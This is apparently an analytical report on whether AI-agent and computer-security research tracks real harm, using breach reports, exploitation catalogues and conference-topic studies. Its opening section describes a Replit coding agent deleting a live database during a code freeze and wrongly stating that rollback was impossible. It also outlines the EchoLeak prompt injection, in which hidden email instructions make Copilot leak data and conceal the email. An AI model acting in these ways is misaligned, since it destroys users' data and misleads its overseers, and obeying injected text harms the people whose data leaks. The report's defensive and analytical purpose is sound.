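# Aligning AI Safety Research Priorities with Field Incident Data

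## Incidents, demonstrated attacks and threat models

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending email, and acts on the results. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it for their own purposes, including a developer that runs its own agents. Agents now delete files and send payments on behalf of their users, and some cause damage. Agent safety researchers study how this damage happens and how to prevent it.

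AI safety researchers cannot study everything, so they and their funders have to decide how to divide research attention, meaning the share of papers, benchmarks, talks or funding that a subject receives. They can base that decision on what operators report, what attackers could do, or what might happen later with more capable systems. The failures that operators report matter because they have already hurt someone. But attackers look for whatever nobody has defended, so researchers who wait for victims will always be too late to prevent the first harm. With the most severe dangers, the first case could do too much damage for researchers to wait and learn from it.

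### Two events from the summer of 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which forbids changes to the live system, but the agent deleted his live production database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin could undo much of the harm. The agent's output stated that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but he tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

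The other event concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything in the message. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and told Microsoft privately. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected.

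People use the word "incident" for both harm in the field and demonstrated attacks. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, apply it to the Copilot flaw and call the flaw a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, although their own timeline notes no exploitation in the wild. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, adopt a definition of "agent incident" that includes demonstrations on shipped products as well as harm in the field. That definition works for their purpose, which is to build tests, but it is a bad one for setting priorities. Suppose someone counts incidents to find out whether attackers or ordinary mistakes do more damage. Replit and EchoLeak would count as one each, although only Replit had a victim. A laboratory could then publish ten demonstrations in a month and shift the count further towards attackers without any change in how many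 people were harmed.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, code Replit as realised harm but EchoLeak as demonstrated only, because nobody has documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Their employer sells agent-security products, so the stricter coding of EchoLeak does not obviously serve the employer's interest.

The lack of known exploitation also does not show that EchoLeak was unimportant. If nobody exploited it, that may be because researchers found the flaw first and kept quiet until Microsoft had fixed it. An attack would also have been harder to notice than a missing database. The victim would have seen, at most, something like a broken image, and the hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email. Microsoft is best placed to know whether anyone used the flaw, but it also has a stake in the answer.

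### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | Meaning | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | A consequence that a real party suffered | Operators and other victims, often through journalists, courts or regulators |
| Near miss | An event in real use that came close to causing harm | Operators, since outsiders seldom see it |
| Demonstrated attack | An attack that researchers showed to work, without a real victim | Security firms, academics, vendors' own testers |
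| Adversarial threat model | A statement of who could deliberately attack or misuse a system, with which abilities and by which route | Security researchers and system designers |
| Speculative threat model | A statement of how harm could come about that people have argued for but not yet seen in the field | Researchers and advisers who study more advanced AI |

The word "incident" is best kept for events in real use in which a system caused harm (realised harm) or came close to it (near misses). An incident is operator-reported if the party running the system, rather than a researcher or an attacker, made it known, as Lemkin did. The rows on threat models can overlap, since people can argue that a deliberate attack is possible before anyone has seen one.

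A case of realised harm shows that the harm can happen under working conditions, with the permissions and carelessness of real operators, but it rarely shows why. Much of the coverage of the Replit case relied on the agent's own explanation, which included "panicking". A model's account of its own conduct is just more output, and this agent's output had already been wrong about the rollback. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues from an insurer's perspective that anyone reconstructing such a loss needs logs, the database state and backup records instead of the agent's narrative.

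Secondary accounts add further errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives "permanent data loss" as the outcome, which the successful rollback contradicts. The entry also describes the agent as inventing data to hide the deletion, but in The Register's chronology Lemkin was complaining of fake data before the database was deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more careful and puts "reportedly" in front of nearly every claim, but this caution does not establish what caused the incident. To investigate the cause, Wang and colleagues later rebuilt the incident alongside a matched control, a copy of the test that differs only in lacking the suspected cause.

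A collection of harms also cannot show how often harm occurs, because calculating a rate requires knowing the exposure, or how much people used the system. A thousand deletions in a million sessions is a far higher rate than the same number in a billion. Collections also suffer from selection bias, because some kinds of event are more likely than others to be noticed, reported or catalogued. Lemkin was posting publicly about his experiment day by day, but if he had restored the data in ten minutes and said nothing, there would have been no incident to catalogue.

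That silent version is close to what safety engineers call a near miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how formal systems in aviation, healthcare and industry gather detailed data on near misses as well as accidents. People can learn from a near miss without suffering a disaster. How much they learn depends on whether the event is a precursor, meaning that it shares part of its causal chain with a possible disaster. If an agent tries to delete a production database and fails only because its password has expired, the attempt is a precursor of a disaster like the Replit deletion, but people would learn little from it about data theft through a malicious email.

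A demonstration proves that an attack works in the configuration the researchers tested. It does not show whether anyone outside the laboratory would use the attack, how many organisations have the same configuration, or whether defenders would notice. Aim's team studied Copilot for about three months before it had a working attack. Some attackers have that patience and most presumably do not, but they need far less of it once someone publishes a method. People who demonstrate attacks also often have something to sell. When Aim disclosed its attack, it was offering its clients protection against similar flaws. None of this makes the finding false, and similar findings in other products support it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

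A demonstrated attack normally has an adversarial threat model behind it, and Reddy and Gujral write out EchoLeak's in full. The adversary wants confidential files or messages. They have no account in the organisation and cannot query Copilot, but they can send an employee email. The employee has Copilot enabled and uses it at least occasionally, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can. The organisation's spam filter lets the message through because it contains only innocuous-looking text. A defender can check each of these assumptions against their own systems and look for one they can make false. As evidence of danger, however, the threat model is an argument and includes no data on how many adversaries are attempting the attack.

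Speculative threat models, such as a lasting loss of human control over advanced AI systems, have the least support from field data and often concern the largest stakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risks with documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Research planners face a milder form of this dilemma, since a wasted research project does less harm than a bad law. An absence of incidents counts against a speculative threat only if systems already in use could have caused the harm and somebody would have noticed. If the threat model concerns capabilities that no current agent has, one would expect no incidents whether the model is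 right or wrong.

### Terms from computer security

Much of the vocabulary, and much of the evidence on whether research follows harm, comes from computer security.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability a unique number. An entry does not show that the flaw matters. EchoLeak's number is CVE-2025-32711. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, "critical", while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rates it at 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under "exploitation". CISA made that assessment three days after publication, so it does not cover later months, but Microsoft had already repaired its servers by then.

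An exploited vulnerability is a flaw that attackers are known to have used against real targets. The number of known exploited vulnerabilities is a lower bound because some exploitation may go undetected.

Breach reports describe intrusions or leaks at organisations, and a single report may cover one case or thousands. They are the closest thing computer security has to a record of actual harm, but the law influences which breaches become public. Kumar and colleagues point to the VERIS Community Database, an open collection whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its sources.

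Prompt injection, the method behind EchoLeak, is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It works because the model receives its operator's request and the attacker's text together and may treat any part of either as an instruction. A programmer can check a date field against a fixed format, but Reddy and Gujral note that free-form language allows no equally strict check. Willison's rule of thumb is that the danger arises wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

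### How AI incident collection began

The AI Incident Database went public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, which share its board with non-profit groups. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, names aviation and computer security as the database's two models. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) describes borrowing aviation's distinction between accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, and incidents, which raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them. He also borrowed the idea of a permanent number that anyone can cite from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of computer security flaws.

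McGregor also cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970, and credits it partly to this habit of self-examination. The figure doesn't show how much of the fall came from the databases and how much from better equipment and training. It relies on passenger miles, a measure of exposure that has no equivalent in AI. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) observe in *From Incidents to Insights* that specialist teams investigate aviation accidents, while the AI Incident Database depends mainly on trade and news media. Ezell and colleagues add that public reports on agents usually omit the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, which could reveal a cause.

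The database's editors also had trouble separating harm from risk. By 2022 they had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no event. Nine or more concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and the editors held these back because none identified a particular Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for reports of this kind. An "incident" is an alleged harm or near harm, and an "issue" is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The split is modelled on CVE, in which people can act on a known vulnerability without waiting for an event. The OECD similarly distinguishes an AI incident from an AI "hazard", which could plausibly lead to one. "Issue" or "hazard" would describe EchoLeak better than "incident" does.

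### The order of the work

Computer security is the place to start, because its practitioners have kept records of breaches and exploited flaws for much longer than anyone has run AI agents. A planner needs to know what those records show about harm, how closely security researchers have followed them, and when researchers were right to study a threat before it had any victims. The planner then has to do the same work for agents with less evidence, by collecting and counting incidents, comparing the results with what researchers study, and testing whether the causes given in incident reports really produce the harm. A count of past incidents will understate both severe threats that have not yet happened and attackers who change their methods once defences improve, so the planner has to allow for these before dividing the research effort.

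## What breach reports and exploitation records say about harm in computer security

Computer security has no single record of harm. Companies that investigate intrusions pool their cases, victims report losses to the police, and government agencies and private firms keep lists of the software flaws that attackers use. Anyone asking whether security research follows harm has to choose one of these records to measure harm, and the answer depends a good deal on that choice.

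### Breach reports

The best-known collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, investigated some of these itself and took others from public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Its analysts code every case in a common scheme that records who acted, what they did and what they affected. They define an incident as any event that compromised the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and call it a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. By these definitions, the Replit deletion would probably be an incident but not a breach, and EchoLeak would be neither.

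Attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and by using stolen credentials in 13%, down from 22%. Verizon calculated these shares from roughly 20,000 breaches, after removing those that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of access.

Some of the fall in the share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials comes from a change in categories. In the 2026 edition, Verizon began tracking pretexting as a separate way in. In pretexting, an attacker invents a situation and talks the victim through it live, for instance by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who cannot log in. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for a response. An attack that starts with a phone call often continues with a stolen password, so counting pretexting separately (6% of breaches) moved some cases out of the credentials category.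 Verizon puts credentials at 16% under the old categories, which means that six percentage points of the fall were real and another three came from the change in categories.

Even the 16% figure understates the role of stolen passwords, because it covers only the first step of an attack. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, which again ranks credentials first. A research funder who used the 13% figure to judge the importance of password theft would underestimate it by a factor of three.

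Verizon also changed its data collection for the edition that reported the rise to 31%. It added contributors and collected data in bulk on ransomware groups and on large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. One flaw in a popular product can give such a campaign hundreds of victims, so the new data probably raised the share of breaches that began with a flaw. It is hard to tell how much of the eleven-point rise came from changes in attackers' behavior and how much came from changes in data collection. Verizon's stated margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error.

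The share of breaches attributed to ordinary mistakes has changed even more. "Miscellaneous errors", such as sending data to the wrong person, fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 8% in the 2026 edition. It seems more likely that a large number of newly collected attacks shrank the errors' share than that employees became more careful. This category is the closest match in breach data to an AI agent deleting a database without any attacker, and someone who took the falling share at face value would conclude that such failures were going away.

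Breach reports also have no denominator. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns readers not to treat the finding that ransomware was present in 48% of breaches as a 48% chance of being hit. An attack enters the data only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and the case reached a contributor in enough detail, so organisations that fought off an attack do not appear.

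### Counting money instead of cases

Verizon's percentages count every breach equally, whether it put the company out of business or disrupted it for an afternoon. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asks victims what they lost. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The ranks below are out of 26 crime types.

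| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 (1st) | $216 million (13th) | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 (2nd) | $122 million (17th) | $1,400 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 (3rd) | $8.6 billion (1st) | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 (9th) | $3.0 billion (2nd) | $123,000 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 (20th) | $32 million (18th) | $9,000 |

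Phishing ranks first in number of complaints but thirteenth in losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal uses email to trick a company into sending a payment, has about an eighth as many complaints and fourteen times the losses. These figures exaggerate the contrast a little because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so if a phishing email led to a fraudulent transfer, the whole loss may be recorded under another type. But the hundredfold difference in average loss is too large to be explained by classification alone.

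The ransomware row is much less reliable. An average loss of $9,000 is hard to reconcile with Verizon's data, in which the median ransom paid was $139,875, even allowing for the 69% of victims who paid nothing. The FBI says its ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring help. Some victims report no loss, and the total excludes those who reported directly to a field office. The FBI calls the result "artificially low". Someone who set research priorities from this table would rank ransomware near the bottom, mostly because victims do not itemise their losses.

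The FBI and Verizon also describe different victims. Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation was also affected, while many of the FBI's complaints come from private people. Fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses reported to the FBI, and a fraudster can sell someone a fake investment without exploiting a software flaw. Even a complete list of software flaws is therefore relevant to only a small part of the money people lose to online crime.

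### Catalogues of exploited flaws

Most security researchers do study flaws, though, and for flaws the standard record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA launched it in November 2021 to tell US federal agencies what to patch first. CISA adds a flaw once the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. By November 2026 the catalogue had 1,766 entries, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*

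An entry in CISA's catalogue records that a flaw was exploited, but not the number of victims or the damage. Its date is the day CISA listed the flaw, which can be years after attackers began using it. CISA listed 287 flaws on the catalogue's first day. An entry also doesn't show whether attackers still exploit the flaw. When Verizon and a research partner checked the 1,526 flaws in the catalogue in February 2026, they detected exploitation of only 991 in the preceding twelve months. In their model, once a flaw had gone about a year without exploitation, attackers were no more likely to exploit it than a flaw they had never used.

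The catalogue is also far from complete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, combined it with other catalogues, individual reports of exploitation and data from a network of honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks on themselves. They counted 3,758 flaws, more than twice CISA's number. Commercial lists are longer as well. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025), a study of CISA's catalogue for industrial equipment, puts confirmed exploitation at about 200 flaws a year. VulnCheck, a company that sells exploitation data, counted 768 flaws publicly reported as exploited in 2024, according to Hurley (2025) in IT Brew. That was 20% more than the year before, an increase the company attributed partly to more organisations sharing what they saw.

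The largest gap appears in data from attack sensors. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) used data from several companies' intrusion detectors and honeypots, which recorded activity against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022. CISA's catalogue contained 5.9% of them.

That figure overstates what CISA missed. Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw, and they could not separate criminals from researchers running scans. Their sensors also miss attacks, because most can recognise only those for which someone has written a signature, and they sit mainly at the public edge of company networks, where they are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. Only about half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue showed any activity on the sensors that month. A flaw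 that a spy uses against only a few embassies may well be in the catalogue without appearing in the sensor data.

*GCVE* (2026), a paper on a decentralised system for identifying flaws, treats such disagreements as "evidence of source diversity" and not as errors. Often that is right, but some of them are errors. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy discovered that one of their data collectors had been recording the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. The same confusion between a demonstration and an attack affects counts of AI incidents, and here it occurred in a database meant to distinguish the two.

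### What share of flaws do attackers exploit?

Estimates of the share of published flaws that attackers ever use differ by more than a factor of ten, though security writers often quote a single percentage. The oldest estimate in the table below comes from a 2020 study that Jacobs also led. The most recent high estimate combines two figures from Empirical Security, where Jacobs is now chief data scientist. The company counts over 19,000 known exploited flaws, and *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives about 318,000 published ones.

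| Estimate | What counts as exploited | Exploited flaws | All flaws considered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and others, 2020 | Evidence of exploitation in the wild | about 4,200 | 76,000, from 2009 to 2018 | 5.5% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | Any attempt on the sensors, July 2016 to December 2022 | 12,243 | 192,035 | 6.4% |
| Empirical Security, 2026 | Known exploitation in its training data | over 19,000 | 318,000 | about 6% |
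| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026 | An entry in a catalogue or a report of exploitation | 3,690 | 418,263 | 0.9% |
| CISA's catalogue alone, 2026 | CISA's confirmation | 1,766 | 418,263 | 0.4% |

The estimates differ mostly in what they count as exploitation. Those near 6% include automated attempts detected by sensors, while those near 1% require a person or organisation to have recorded the exploitation. The totals they divide by matter much less. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's total is about 100,000 larger than Empirical Security's, perhaps because their index includes entries that others discard, but using the smaller total would raise their share to only 1.2%.

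The share of flaws counted as exploited also depends on how recent the flaws are. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that, among flaws that attackers eventually use, half are first attacked within about four and a half months of publication. Any count that includes recent flaws will therefore miss some later attacks, and recent flaws are a growing part of the total. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now expects about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). If researchers using AI tools publish flaws faster than attackers exploit them, the exploited share will fall even though no one is safer.

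All these estimates show that attackers do not exploit the great majority of CVEs, but none of them measures harm. Cyentia Institute also reports that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than a tenth of organisations. By its estimate, 6% of published flaws are exploited, so fewer than three published flaws in a thousand reach that many organisations.

### Choosing which flaws to patch

Companies, like research planners, have to choose what to work on, because they cannot fix everything. Jacobs and colleagues cite industry data in which companies fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Many cannot keep up even with CISA's short catalogue. Organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, while the number of these flaws at the median organisation rose from 11 to 16.

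Defenders have traditionally chosen which vulnerabilities to fix first by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale on which Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3. The score measures how bad exploitation would be and how easy the flaw is to reach, but not how likely anyone is to try.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, is meant to supply that probability. Its developers collect daily records of exploitation attempts and train a machine-learning model on features of each flaw, such as its vendor, its age, the wording of its description and whether exploit code is public. The 2023 version used 1,477 features. Each day the model estimates, for every published CVE, the probability that sensors will detect exploitation in the next 30 days. An EPSS score is a forecast, whereas a KEV entry records exploitation that has already been observed.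 *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) warns against multiplying the two, since exploitation of a flaw that attackers have already used has not become "more probable".

To compare such methods, Jacobs and colleagues use two measures:

- coverage = exploited flaws that the company fixed ÷ all exploited flaws
- efficiency = exploited flaws that the company fixed ÷ all flaws that it fixed

A company that patches every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency, and one that patches only a single, correctly chosen flaw has the reverse. A research programme can be judged in much the same way, by how much of the harm it addresses (coverage) and how much of its work addresses harm (efficiency).

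Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a realistic test on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and assumed a security team could examine 5% of the flaws, or 1,919. They counted as exploited the 40 of these flaws that CISA added to its catalogue in the 180 days after each decision.

A team that worked down from the highest severity score would have picked 5 of the 40, for a coverage of 12.5% (5 ÷ 40) and an efficiency of 0.26% (5 ÷ 1,919). A team that used EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, would have picked 16 for the same work, about three times as many. Its coverage would have been 40% and its efficiency 0.83%.

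Severity scores did badly partly because they barely distinguish among the worst flaws. So many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule, earliest publication first, decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even with the luckiest tie-break, severity would have caught only 9, well short of EPSS's 16. But EPSS still missed 24 of the 40, and its advantage did not carry over to flaws from the first three months of 2026. CISA later listed 11 of those, of which severity caught 4 and EPSS 3. With numbers that small, a different tie-break could reverse the order, so the 2026 result does not favour either method.

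Jacobs and colleagues, who built EPSS, had reported a much larger advantage for it. With enough capacity to patch about 15% of all CVEs, prioritizing by severity gave 33.5% coverage and 6.1% efficiency, while EPSS gave 90.4% and 24.1%. Their test was easier in two ways. It included old flaws, some of which attackers have used for years, while Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at new flaws that CISA had not yet listed. It also defined exploitation by the same kind of sensor data that the model had learned from. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model, which makes outside tests like the one from Milan more valuable. The Milan test used the fourth version of EPSS. Empirical Security measured a 23% improvement in the fifth, released in June 2026, on its own benchmark.

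In the December 2022 data, patching only the flaws in CISA's catalogue meant fixing just 0.5% of all CVEs, which gave an efficiency of 53.2% but a coverage of 5.9%. Patching every flaw with a severity of 7 or more covered 82.1% of exploited flaws but meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs. EPSS reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of them. The best rule for a company depends on how much it can patch and how much harm a missed flaw would do.

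None of these figures accounts for that cost. EPSS gives the same score to a flaw in a hospital's patient records and one in a hobbyist's web forum if attackers are equally likely to try to exploit them. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, agencies must now consider how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them, as well as whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.

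## How closely security research follows that harm

Studies of research attention in computer security mostly count conference papers and talks. Security researchers publish their main results at conferences, the four most prestigious being the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Comparing these papers with harm requires sorting them by subject, and different ways of sorting give different estimates of how much attention each subject gets.

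### What speakers cover at conferences

*Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2026) covers 9,728 abstracts from 2014 to 2022, with 4,089 from the four academic conferences and 5,639 from six industry conferences. Four of the industry conferences are for security professionals (Black Hat, DEFCON, RSA and Gartner) and two are for cyber insurers (Advisen and NetDiligence). GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, labelled each abstract as offensive (about attacking systems), defensive or neutral. It then matched the defensive abstracts to a US government framework with five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting incidents, responding to them and recovering from them. It matched the offensive abstracts to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

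The mix of topics barely changed in nine years. Talks on governance and risk assessment became slightly more common, and talks on protective technology slightly less common. Attackers seem to have changed more. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, described ransomware as increasingly popular and the theft of account credentials as declining. Ransomware would fall under ATT&CK's "impact" tactic, but Walter and colleagues found only a subtle shift towards that tactic.

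Speakers at every conference said little about recovery, the work of getting a victim running again, although ransomware victims need it. Academic conferences were among those that covered it least. Advisen covered it most, presumably because insurers pay for it. Some academics study the aftermath of attacks but publish elsewhere, such as in a specialist digital forensics journal that Walter and colleagues mention but did not include in their sample.

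Only 5% of academic authors also presented at an industry security or insurance conference. Similarly few industry security speakers (7%) and insurance speakers (4%) presented at another kind of conference. Academics therefore seldom present at the same conferences as the people who handle claims and respond to breaches, though they may well read those people's reports.

The topic labels are the weak part of this study. Walter and colleagues checked them with a second method, which measures how closely an abstract's wording resembles the official description of each category. The two methods agreed on 67% of the labels for attack tactics and 81% of those for defence. The researchers call this "disappointing", and it is worse than it looks because some agreement is expected by chance. They tuned the second method to assign as many labels as the first, and two methods that did so at random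 would agree at least half the time. Random agreement is much higher for rare labels. If each method gave a label to a random 3% of abstracts, they would agree on 94% of all abstracts. The actual agreement on "execution", the tactic of running malicious code, was 52%, barely above the 50% minimum expected by chance. The language model also found more of the defensive framework in offensive talks than in defensive ones.

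Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of abstracts, so some broad findings can still hold. The evidence that researchers neglect recovery is fairly strong, because the same model did detect incident response and recovery in the insurers' talks. The finding that topics stayed stable is less reliable, because a classifier that assigns many labels almost at random will produce a nearly flat trend whatever researchers are doing.

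### Forty years of topics

Another approach is to let an algorithm group papers by their wording, without a framework fixed in advance. *A Data-Driven Reflection on 36 Years of Security and Privacy Research* (Baset and Denning, 2019) did this for papers from the four leading conferences between 1980 and 2015, to help the community make informed decisions about future research. It analyzed trends in topics and authorship, which can show where attention went but not how much harm each topic involved.

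*Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 13,134 papers from eleven conferences between 1980 and 2023. An algorithm sorted the papers into 100 topics, and human checkers found the assigned topic suitable for about 85% of a sample of papers. The largest topic, with 469 papers, was processor side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical traces such as how long a computation takes. Android apps came next with 448, followed by cryptographic protocols with 423 and blockchain with 414.

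These finer topics did change over time. Secure databases led in the early decades, and intrusion detection and Android apps later led for six years each. Papers on the security of machine learning, spread over five topics, rose from 68 in 2020 to 173 in 2023. This is compatible with the stability that Walter and colleagues found, because they sorted papers by function, while Demir and colleagues sorted them mostly by technology. A 2013 paper on detecting malicious Android apps and a 2023 paper on detecting attacks against neural networks belong to different topics but share the same function, detection. Security researchers seem to move quickly to new technologies and then ask the same kinds of questions about them.

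Security researchers also respond to new laws. Papers on data privacy practices and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, grew by 400% in the last five years of the data, more than any other leading topic. Demir and colleagues say that high-profile attacks have also steered research towards threat intelligence and resilience. That is plausible, but their dataset covers only papers and authors, so it cannot confirm a link to incidents.

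Comparing topic counts with harm can mislead, because the algorithm gave each paper only one topic. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials in 39% of breaches, yet only 117 of the papers fall under password security and guessing attacks, a quarter of the number on processor side channels. But another 122 papers concern logging in to websites and 189 concern biometrics, and many of these address the same weakness. Depending on which topics one counts, researchers wrote either 117 papers on stolen passwords or more than 400.

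### CVE numbers as a sign of impact

Security researchers commonly try to show that their work matters outside the laboratory by listing the CVE numbers of the flaws they found. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice at the four leading security conferences. The share of papers that mention a CVE rose from 10.7% in 2010–2014 to 18.7% in 2020–2024.

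For the later period, they found 304 papers that claimed a total of 1,803 CVEs as their own discoveries. They then traced how the maintainers of the affected software had responded to each CVE, and at least two experts judged every case.

| What happened to the reported flaw | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers fixed it | 1,135 | 63% |
| Maintainers confirmed it but had not fixed it | 54 | 3% |
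| The CVE entry was still withheld from the public | 274 | 15% |
| Public information did not reveal the outcome | 161 | 9% |
| Nobody appeared to maintain the software any more | 101 | 6% |
| Maintainers disputed the flaw or its effect on security | 52 | 3% |
| Maintainers ignored the report | 26 | 1% |

Schloegel and colleagues add up the last five rows and count 34% of the CVEs as unconfirmed or disputed. The status of most of these is unknown, and maintainers objected to only 3%. Of the 274 withheld entries, 175 came from papers published in 2024, and some of those authors were probably still waiting for a fix. Leaving out the withheld entries lowers the unconfirmed or disputed share to 22%.

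A few papers account for the worst cases. One claimed 61 CVEs, of which 32 were in discontinued products whose vendor never replied. The vendor had last updated the firmware eleven years before the paper appeared. Researchers can obtain such CVE identifiers because some issuing organisations assign them for software they do not maintain, often with little checking.

The 63% that maintainers fixed are more interesting for setting research priorities. A fix shows that a maintainer took the report seriously, but maintainers also fix flaws that nobody would have attacked. Schloegel and colleagues did not check how many of the 1,803 flaws attackers later used. If these flaws were typical of all published ones, attackers would have used between about 1% and 6% of them. The share could be higher, since attackers can learn from a conference paper how a flaw works, or lower, since some of the software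 has few users.

Schloegel and colleagues also surveyed 103 people, about two thirds of them professors and nearly all with experience as both authors and reviewers. Of these, 54% wrongly believed that someone must verify a flaw before it gets a CVE number. As authors, 71% said they try to obtain CVEs for flaws they discover, and 35% said a reviewer had asked for them. Among reviewers, 68% said CVEs improve their impression of a paper, but only 10% of respondents thought CVEs should help a paper get accepted.

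It is less clear how much CVEs change reviewers' decisions. Schloegel and colleagues showed survey respondents an invented abstract before telling them what the survey was about. Half saw a version that mentioned "several CVEs", and half saw one that mentioned "several vulnerabilities". The two groups rated the work's real-world impact similarly, but with only about fifty people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. However, at the 2024 IEEE symposium, public review summaries for five of 19 accepted papers with CVEs listed the CVEs among the reasons for acceptance.

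The survey also included a question about how a paper could best demonstrate real-world impact. Respondents preferred tests on popular real-world targets and ranked CVEs last of six options. The options did not include evidence that attackers had used a flaw or that anyone had suffered a loss.

### Setting papers against losses

None of these studies compares its counts with breaches or losses. Such comparisons are hard to find, even for email payment fraud and ransomware, where good loss data would make them especially useful. Some may exist in criminology or economics, which security researchers do not always read.

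Published figures allow a rough comparison. Business email compromise ranks near the top of the FBI's loss figures, and ransomware is common in the breaches Verizon reports on. Neither appears in any of the 100 topic labels in Demir and colleagues' study. Papers on ransomware are probably among the 230 on malware, however, and papers on payment fraud may be under email security or user awareness. The study also left out journals and any conference that does not specialise in security. The missing labels show at most that neither subject formed a large, distinct group at eleven technical conferences.

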